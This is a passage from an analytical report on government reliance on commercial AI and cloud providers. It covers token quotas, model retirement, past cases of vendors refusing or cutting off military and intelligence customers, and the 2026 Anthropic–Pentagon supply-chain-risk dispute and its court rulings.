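A customer can avoid the queue by reserving capacity. Amazon and Microsoft have sold "provisioned throughput", a guaranteed rate of processing that the customer pays for even when it goes unused. Reserving enough for a crisis means paying for idle machines the rest of the time. An agency that reserves only enough for an ordinary week will have to compete for the rest during an emergency, possibly with other agencies responding to the same one.

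The number of chips on an isolated classified network limits how much AI its users can run, because the network can't use chips in the vendor's commercial data centers. A bigger budget helps only after someone has installed and accredited more machines.

Vendors also retire old models, because keeping them running ties up chips that newer models could use. As of 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model on its own service, and Amazon promised at least six months for models on its Bedrock service. A private company can usually switch models in 60 days, but a defense agency may not be able to, given that ChatGPT needed months of security testing before it reached GenAI.mil. An agency could therefore lose an approved model before the replacement passes testing. A retirement applies to all customers, however they use the model, but it could disrupt an agency with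 a fragile system built on the old version as much as a deliberate cut-off would.

### Whether a cap can restrain misuse

An analyst might use a model to search for phones that were near a certain building. The model writes a short database query and reads back a table of perhaps 40 phones, using around 2,000 tokens, so a monthly allotment of 200,000 tokens would allow about 100 such searches. Summarizing a 200-page regulation takes about 130,000 tokens for one reading, so a colleague with the same allotment would reach the cap partway through a second regulation. The cap therefore stops harmless work like summarizing regulations long before it stops the phone searches.

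A cap works better against surveillance that requires the model to read everything. If an agency had a model read 1,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a million people, it would use a billion tokens a day, and a package of 100 million would last less than two and a half hours. But at $5 per million tokens, this would cost $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, so the agency could easily afford a larger quota. The vendor could stop the program only by refusing to sell more, and it would have no reason to refuse unless it knew what the tokens were for.

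The cap may still do some good, because an official who needs a thousand times the usual allotment has to explain the request to an administrator or a budget office, and the explanation leaves a record. This internal check depends on the person who approves the request. The Army's automatic top-ups removed even this limited safeguard.

Garciga's remark in 2025 suggests that a budget can also lead an agency to forbid particular purposes. The Army was tightening its rules on use cases because tokens were expensive. But an agency that restricts use to save money will forbid the purposes that give poor value, so it would still allow surveillance that is cheap and effective.

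### What stops first

Suhy complains that the Army's throttle hit the most valuable work just as hard as the least valuable. It probably hit some valuable work harder. A clerk who uses 20,000 tokens a month never notices a limit of 200,000, while an engineer testing code can reach it in a morning, so it makes sense that the email went to a research and engineering command. An equal cap first restricts the work that uses the most tokens, and a monthly quota also restricts work due in the last week of the month. Agents are especially vulnerable because one that runs out of tokens mid-task may leave the job half done, such as a program with only some of its files converted.

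Suhy wants administrators to set limits by type of work, send simple requests to cheaper models and keep a reserve that routine work can't use. Palantir's platform already does some of this by letting customers reserve capacity for critical work. Deciding what counts as critical is difficult. If users label their own requests, most will label them critical, and administrators can't do the labeling unless they know in some detail what everyone is doing.

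Suhy proposes giving program managers near-real-time records of token use by user, task and model. An inspector general could also search these records for forbidden uses, which the vendor usually can't see. But the agency would own the records, and an analyst running a forbidden search is unlikely to label it honestly.

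## Cases in which providers refused or cut off military customers

Since 2018, a few technology companies have given up military work or shut off a service that military or intelligence agencies were using. Most of the publicized cases involve image recognition, satellite internet or cloud storage rather than large language models. But the companies relied on terms of service, control of the hardware and contracts that expire, all of which AI vendors also have.

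### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google joined as a subcontractor that September and said its software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Leaked emails later showed that its sales staff hoped the work would grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

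Google's own engineers were building software for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, so the company did not have to detect the military use. Most other employees learned of the work through internal discussions early in 2018, shortly before the news site Gizmodo broke the story in March. Thousands of them signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google had no published rule against such work at the time. It released its AI principles six days later, including a promise, dropped in 2025, not to develop AI for weapons.

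Google kept working until the contract expired in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find another vendor. Letting a contract expire is the safest way for a vendor to refuse, because it doesn't breach the contract, and it is also the least disruptive for the customer.

Palantir took over Google's work on Project Maven, according to press reports in December 2019, and other companies also joined. In a leaked email, Google's top lawyer told staff that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's engineers left the project, but its data centers may still have been used for a small part of it. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for Maven's successor system to about $1.3 billion. If Google's departure delayed the program, the delay was too small to leave much evidence.

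The Pentagon had willing suppliers. In July 2018, seven weeks after Greene's announcement, an Amazon vice president told a security conference that the company was "unwaveringly committed to the U.S. government" (The Intercept, 2018). Amazon workers were protesting at the time against the company's sales of facial recognition software to the police.

Google's employees have not repeated their success. In 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel. Israel Wullman (2026), in a Hebrew-language article for the news site ynet, reports that a group of researchers at Google's AI division, DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over sales of AI for military use, while the company was expanding its military business. They considered Google's oversight of those uses inadequate and said colleagues kept quiet for fear of harming their careers.

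### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service, not an AI product. Its owner, SpaceX, runs the network continuously and can decide where it works, so Starlink is much more like an AI model running on the vendor's own servers than one running on an isolated classified network.

Ukraine began using Starlink days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and it soon carried much of the army's communications. SpaceX's terms stated that the service was not intended for use in weapons. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that SpaceX had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink offensively and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones. The rule is hard to apply because a soldier can use the same terminal to send target coordinates and to call home.

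SpaceX can see roughly where its terminals are, so it can tell when a unit has moved into a new area, but usually not what the unit is doing there. In the Crimea episode, though, Ukraine told the company what it wanted.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk originally reported that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea in September 2022, and that Ukrainian naval drones approaching the Russian fleet had then lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that SpaceX had turned nothing off because coverage there had never been active. He said he had declined an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because that would have made the company complicit in a "major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that US sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without the government's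 approval.

According to the corrected account, SpaceX refused to provide a new service and did not interrupt an existing one. That difference would matter more to a lawyer than it did to the drones' operators, who apparently thought they had coverage. Musk's two reasons also have different implications for who made the decision about the war: a private executive if he refused because he was worried about escalation, or the US government if sanctions had already settled the matter.

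Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including parts of Ukraine's Kherson region in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the south. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals lost service, drone operators lost their video, artillery units had trouble aiming, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled. Reuters relied on three people familiar with the order and on Ukrainian soldiers and officials. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had said earlier in 2025 that he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals.

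Other reporters had described outages at the front in October 2022. One explanation at the time was that SpaceX limited service in Russian-held territory to keep Russian troops from using it, and was slow to update its map as the front moved. That could explain why terminals failed in newly liberated villages even if Musk gave no order, but it doesn't fit well with units abruptly losing coverage they already had. Reuters' account of the outage seems more likely than not to be right, though Musk's reasons are less certain.

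The interruption would have taken effect within minutes, with no notice, and Ukraine had no substitute. Ukraine responded by using Starlink more. In June 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for some of the service, and the New York Times reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where several hundred new terminals would work. This shifted some control over Ukraine's service from Musk to Washington. In early 2025, Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal, which Musk denied. Europe's main alternative, Eutelsat, had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine that April, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink.

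SpaceX has also cut off Russian units that were using smuggled Starlink terminals. In February 2026, it worked with Ukraine's defense ministry to restrict service in Ukraine to registered terminals. Ukraine supplied the list of registered terminals, information that a vendor usually lacks.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic spying agency, similar in function to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving intelligence material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The main account of what followed is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025 as part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence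 sources and had leaked Microsoft documents.

According to the investigation, the unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. A segregated area in Azure let it store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, whether or not it suspected them. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes. Several insisted it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

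The reported size of the archive varies because the figures cover different things. The leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, but that total could include data from any of the dozens of Israeli units that were customers. The intercepted calls took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to a later Guardian article that the Irish Examiner ran as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

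Microsoft invoked its standard terms of service, which it said forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. This wording let Microsoft find a violation without deciding whether anyone had broken Israeli law. Its AI code of conduct also bans "unlawful" surveillance, but the Israeli military maintains that it acts within the law, and a dispute about that could have lasted for years.

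Microsoft investigated twice whether the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms of service, and reached different results. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm, which had interviewed dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the ministry had done so. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune, noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report.

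The Guardian published its article on August 6. On August 15 Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, and this one found support for parts of the story. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the method to employees in a message published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's files. They found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

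Microsoft was limited by its privacy commitments to customers. Smith wrote that the Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", and he did not mention encryption or any other technical barrier. The company had good commercial reasons to keep those commitments, since a bank that saw Microsoft search an army's files might worry about its own. But keeping them leaves a provider in much the same position as if it had no technical means of looking at the files.

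The billing records presumably existed in May too, but they didn't show what the ministry was storing. Press reports identified a unit, a purpose and a place to look. Usage records that are too vague to prompt an allegation can apparently still confirm a specific one.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft employees already knew. A spokesperson told +972 Magazine that the company had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only 10 minutes. But according to a leaked document, Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit daily. An intelligence source said of the staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", given that the unit had run out of space for audio files. Both accounts could be true if some employees knew and did not tell headquarters, possibly because their Israeli security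 clearances forbade it. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), gives this some support, since one of its five follow-up steps is a review of how the company manages employees' clearances outside the United States.

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. The ministry still buys Microsoft's software, consulting, cloud storage and AI translation, and the company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In its final report, Microsoft said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but did not say how the ministry responded.

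Microsoft announced the decision on September 25, which was 50 days after the Guardian's article and more than three years after the project began. It had informed the ministry the week before. Microsoft issued the notice, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts, while the review was still under way, so it acted on partial findings.

The unit had already moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article, according to the Irish Examiner. An archive of 8,000 terabytes takes about a week to copy at 100 gigabits per second, so the move was feasible for an agency with fast connections. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military would comment, and no one has publicly confirmed that the data arrived there.

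Microsoft ended an intelligence agency's use of its services, which almost no provider had publicly done before. The legal analysis site Lawfare called this a "kill switch" that a private company had used on state surveillance, but that is only partly right, because the archive survived. The customer had seen the same newspaper report as Microsoft and saved the archive before Microsoft acted. To prevent that, Microsoft would have had to freeze the data based on a press report, before any review, and few governments would store anything with a company that did so.

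The cutoff probably still disrupted the unit's work. It had to rebuild software that engineers had tailored to Azure, and it lost Microsoft's AI tools for at least a while. No cost figures are public. One source told +972 Magazine that using Microsoft had cost significantly more than buying servers would have, which suggests that the unit could have brought some of the work in-house. Microsoft was able to act when it learned that the unit had broken its rule, but the unit could take its work elsewhere.

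### Project Nimbus

Israeli officials had worried about being cut off long before Microsoft did it. In 2022 the justice ministry warned that European supply-chain laws could lead to court orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to documents cited by +972 Magazine. In 2021 the government had signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to its agencies and military.

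In October 2025 the same three outlets reported on leaked finance ministry documents about Nimbus, including what they described as a finalized version of the contract. One provision forbids the companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, according to a version of the article in The Wire. A company that withdrew would reportedly face financial and legal penalties. (Another provision has the companies signal that a foreign authority has obtained Israeli data by paying Israel a sum based on that country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States.)

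Google denied any wrongdoing. Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) quotes Google's statement that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract" and that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. The reporters say they saw the contract as well as the request, so the first point does not answer them. Google could settle the dispute by publishing the clause. Amazon told Android Authority how it handles legal demands for data but did not mention the ban on suspension.

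Google has also said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work. In *Google and Amazon* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) contrasts this with reports that Israel may use anything in Google's cloud catalog for any purpose. EFF wrote to both companies in 2024. Amazon never answered, and Google repeatedly promised to reply. An earlier press report, *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*, said the companies could not deny service to particular arms of the Israeli government, including the military, and that Google apparently could not monitor what Israel did.

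If these accounts are right, the contract overrides the written rule, the providers don't look for breaches, and neither has publicly stopped anything. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarized a further Guardian investigation, which alleged that in early 2024 an Israeli military department sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv for facial recognition. Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. The upload came more than a year before Unit 8200 left Azure, so these were not the files from Microsoft. But it suggests that Amazon was already a familiar supplier when the unit needed another provider.

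GSA's standard terms contain a ban on suspension similar to the one reported in the Nimbus contract, which critics treat as scandalous. GSA's terms leave the vendor's rule in force while the two sides argue about it, whereas the Nimbus contract reportedly overrides the rule. Any government that takes its dependence on vendors seriously will want some protection of this kind.

Even a strong clause hasn't fully reassured Israel. Its AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 about relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centers, The Jerusalem Post reported. A contract can't bind the American government, which could order either company to stop service.

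### The International Criminal Court's email

The International Criminal Court case is relevant because a government applied pressure through a vendor, although the court is not a military customer and the service involved was email rather than AI.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had sought an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. This restriction came from the government rather than a usage policy, and Microsoft didn't have to find out for itself whom it covered because the government published Khan's name.

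In May of that year, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Smith denied that Microsoft had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements are compatible, because the court, as the customer, kept its service while one of its users lost an account. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators cut off his account, and exactly when.

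The distinction hardly mattered to Khan, but it mattered a little more to other European institutions because it suggests that sanctions on an individual needn't shut down the whole organization, although a wider order could. Sanctions on the court itself would have left Microsoft much less room to negotiate.

In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. That month the European Commission opened a tender for up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services, which are less exposed to foreign control. Denmark's digital ministry had already begun moving away from Microsoft's office software, partly because of tension with Washington over Greenland.

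In April 2025, after the sanctions but before the story broke, Microsoft had promised to go to court against any order to suspend cloud services in Europe, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. The second promise may be more useful than the first, because a company that sues over an order normally has to obey it while the case proceeds, which could take years. But the code would help only if the partners also had the machines and staff to run it.

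Europe has remained dependent on American providers despite all this. In September 2026 Amazon said that NATO had approved its cloud for use in every member state with information marked "NATO Restricted", the alliance's lowest classification level. It was the first cloud provider to get this clearance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*. Switching is harder for an alliance that wants large amounts of secure computing soon than for a small court changing its word processor, because the alliance has few places to buy it outside the United States.

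### Refusals that nobody hears about

These cases, like Anthropic's refusal in 2026, became public through leaks, protests or a dispute. A vendor that privately turns down a defense contract has no reason to announce it, and the officer who offered the work has no reason to complain if another vendor will take it. Even organized pressure often starts in private. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups sent their demands to Microsoft confidentially before publishing the letter in October.

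The public record also omits unnoticed breaches, which could far outnumber the known ones. The Azure project ran for over three years, and Microsoft's first review missed it. It would probably still look like an ordinary storage contract if 11 people had not talked to reporters. Nobody can calculate a rate from the public record, because the total numbers of breaches and refused requests are unknown.

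In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and interviewed some of them. He found that the industry generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but that procurement rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. People who agree to a survey about defense contracts may view them more favorably than their colleagues do, and the research predates the contracts for large language models. Still, this limited evidence suggests that refusals on principle were unusual and that many companies stayed away because of the procurement process.

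Microsoft's withdrawal shows that a large provider may enforce its terms even against an allied intelligence agency. The Maven and Unit 8200 cases both show that a provider can leave without ending the program. The Starlink case in 2022 differed mainly because Ukraine had no alternative provider. Google and Microsoft both acted under pressure from employees, but this doesn't show that protest usually works, because failed protests get less attention and decisions made quietly get none.

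| Case | Rule invoked | How the provider learned | What it stopped | How quickly | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | None at the time; AI principles followed | Its own engineers did the work; employees protested | Renewal of the contract | Nine months' notice | Gave the work to Palantir and others |
| SpaceX, Crimea (2022) | Musk cited escalation, later US sanctions | Ukraine asked for coverage | Declined to extend service, on the corrected account | At once | Kept using Starlink and attacked Sevastopol by other means or routes |
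| SpaceX, Kherson (2022) | None stated; SpaceX disputes the episode | Location of terminals, presumably | Coverage in parts of the front, according to Reuters | Minutes, without notice | Kept using Starlink; the Pentagon later paid for some service |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 (2025) | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Press investigation, then its own business records | Specified storage and AI services | 50 days after publication | Had already moved the data, reportedly planning to use Amazon |
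| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus (2021 onward) | Their usage policies, which the contract reportedly overrides | Press reports; Amazon says it has no "visibility" | Nothing publicly known | Not applicable | Continues to use both clouds |
| Microsoft, International Criminal Court (2025) | US sanctions | The government named the prosecutor | One official's email; who disconnected it is unclear | Within about three months of the sanctions | Khan moved to Proton Mail; the court chose openDesk |

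## The Anthropic dispute: negotiation record and court rulings

Anthropic publicly refused a contract term in its dispute with the Pentagon on February 26, 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Within a week, the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far reached opposite results.

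### What the court file contains

Most of the publicly verifiable information about the dispute comes from the August 27 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin drew on sworn declarations and on the administrative record, the documents the government certified as the basis for its decision. That record includes about 46 pages of emails between Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, and Michael's four-page memorandum against the company.

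The court file is good evidence of dates, of what people put in writing and of what each side would swear to, but weaker evidence of motives and conversations. According to Parloff, both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on paper, so nobody cross-examined either man. A fact counts as undisputed if the other side offers no real evidence against it, and sometimes the other side offers none only because its lawyers thought the point didn't matter. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave the account of the decisive meeting on February 24. The Pentagon had its own people at the meeting and did not contradict her, so she is probably right about the main points.

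The record has large gaps. Apart from a vendor's background report on Anthropic, every document the government offered to support the designation dates from March 2 or later, so the record does not show its earlier deliberations, if there were any. Lin's order quotes almost nothing from the draft clauses that Amodei and Michael exchanged, and it mentions no plan to use Claude for the two purposes that Anthropic refused. The two sides may have disagreed over a principle, or the Pentagon may have had uses in mind that it would not disclose publicly.

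### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's usage restrictions as a security problem when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In the fall, the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". (Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then called for a similar term in all the department's AI contracts.) Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

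Some of Anthropic's reasons were technical. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company thought that the law had not kept up with the technology and that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". In a January 15 email, Amodei said the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and denied second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

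Anthropic also argued on moral grounds that abandoning the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Pentagon could try to answer an objection about reliability with test results, and that objection would no longer apply once the models were good enough. But an objection to mass surveillance on principle only gets stronger as the models improve, so the Pentagon had some reason to wonder whether any evidence would ever satisfy the company.

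The Pentagon held that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add to them. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier makes a military decision when it refuses to sell for a particular purpose.

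### Michael's case against the company

Michael's memorandum of March 2 describes a risk that rose in steps, from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat". Nobody disputes the first step, Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on December 4, 2025. In a declaration nearly four months after the meeting, he swore that the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to "call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the two bans. Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the bans.

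Michael understandably worried that a commander with two minutes to respond to a drone swarm couldn't wait for someone at Anthropic to answer the phone. But without the offer, the contract would have given that commander no permission, so the offer loosened the ban even if it was useless in an emergency. Anthropic couldn't have blocked the commander anyway, since it has no control over a deployed model. A clause defining emergencies in advance might have satisfied both sides, but Lin's order does not show whether anyone drafted one.

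Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. But officials were talking to reporters too. News stories quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei complained to Michael about senior officials' public statements.

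Michael's last complaint was about the Anthropic executive who had asked a Pentagon software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, identifies the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Both details come from press reports that Anthropic put into the record. Michael wrote that the episode left him unsure whether the company would "cause their software to stop working".

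Lin could not tell whether the executive had asked if Claude was up to the task or if the task was legal or right. Michael concedes in his own memorandum that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and the company later suggested there had been a misunderstanding. On this evidence, Anthropic asked a question and took no further action. A customer might still worry about what Anthropic would have done if it had disliked the answer.

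### From ultimatum to designation

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Heck. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He did not describe the models as unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

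Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential. Both make sense if the danger is dependence, since a supplier's refusal does more harm when nobody can replace it. But they do conflict if the danger is sabotage, because no sensible official would force a suspected saboteur to build models for the military.

Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Trump posted his order to the agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, and ended with "This decision is final." Just Security's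 *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* noted that no information yet suggested the department had carried out the decision.

Michael dated his memorandum Monday, March 2, one business day after the post, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei contract language, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was running out of time. It seems that he wanted the contract term and that the designation was partly a way to get it, since he is unlikely to have believed that signing a contract would make a saboteur safe.

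### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global electronics industry would expose military networks to attack. That statute applies to the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agencies across the government can use it. Its definition of supply chain risk closely follows the earlier one, with several changes.

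| Part of the definition | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts named | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" | The same, plus "extract data" |
| Other acts covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages of a product's life | Eight, from design to maintenance | The same eight, plus "disposition, or retirement" |
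| Target | A national security system | "covered articles", such as software and computing services |
| Purpose or effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the articles, or information on them |

Most of the litigation concerns the first and third rows. If Anthropic openly told the Pentagon that its next model would decline to select human targets, the government would have to argue under the 2010 law that a supplier with a top secret clearance is an adversary and that an announced feature subverts a system. Under the 2018 law, Anthropic is plainly a "person", so the remaining question would be whether training a model to refuse counts as manipulating its design so as to deny a function. In ordinary English it could, though "manipulate" often suggests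 something underhand.

The procedures also differ. The 2018 law normally entitles a company to notice and 30 days to respond before the agency decides, but the agency can postpone the notice if an urgent national security interest requires it. The 2010 law doesn't require notice or a chance to respond. It relies on internal checks and reports to Congress, presumably because its likely targets were foreign.

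Anthropic had to go to two courts because the 2018 law sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, where a company can petition within 60 days of the notice, as Lawfare explained. Anthropic challenged the February 27 orders and the designation under the 2010 law in the federal district court in San Francisco. The 2010 law restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its reasons. Lawfare argued early on that Anthropic had several ways around this restriction, and the government eventually filed its whole record on the public docket.

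### The district court's ruling

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking both February 27 orders and the designation under the 2010 law. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims.

The first was retaliation. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for speaking on matters of public concern. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor", and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way regardless. Lin found direct evidence of the motive in Hegseth's post, where he accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and in Michael's memorandum, where he described its conduct in the press as part of the risk.

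The government replied that it would have treated a company the same way for refusing the term silently. Lin disagreed, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone. She also noted that the government's lawyers now said they feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract allowed, and concluded that signing would not have spared Anthropic from punishment.

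That conclusion seems doubtful, because signing would very likely have ended the matter. Hegseth's ultimatum offered Anthropic a way out if it signed, and Michael was still seeking a signature after the designation. The breadth of the government's response is stronger evidence for Lin's view. Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon contract term doesn't explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated civilian work.

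Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a buyer, but Lin held that a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went far beyond managing a contract. She also thought Anthropic would have won under the more lenient test. At the July hearing, she asked whether the government could terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

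Anthropic also won on due process. Lin held that the government cannot damage a company's reputation and take away its right to compete for federal work without first giving notice and a chance to respond, unless there is real urgency. She relied heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Notice would have been useful here because Anthropic could have corrected a mistake about deployed models that was the basis for the main risk cited in the memorandum, interference during an operation.

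Lin read the statute's 2010 definition as covering covert acts or hacks, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. Michael swore that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent identical letters to six committees without discussing any such measures.

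The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But he had never withdrawn the order, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it.

Finally, Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Her evidence included that the memorandum came one business day after Hegseth's post, and that the government was still interested in working with Anthropic. She also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April. That deployment is difficult to reconcile with calling Anthropic hostile, even if an agency might accept some risk for a unique cybersecurity tool.

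Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. She also said that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Her ruling therefore protects a vendor with usage restrictions only from punishment that goes beyond losing a customer.

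Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, agreed that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His argument about uncertainty is a good reason not to buy from Anthropic, but a much weaker justification for banning civilian agencies from using its products.

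### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

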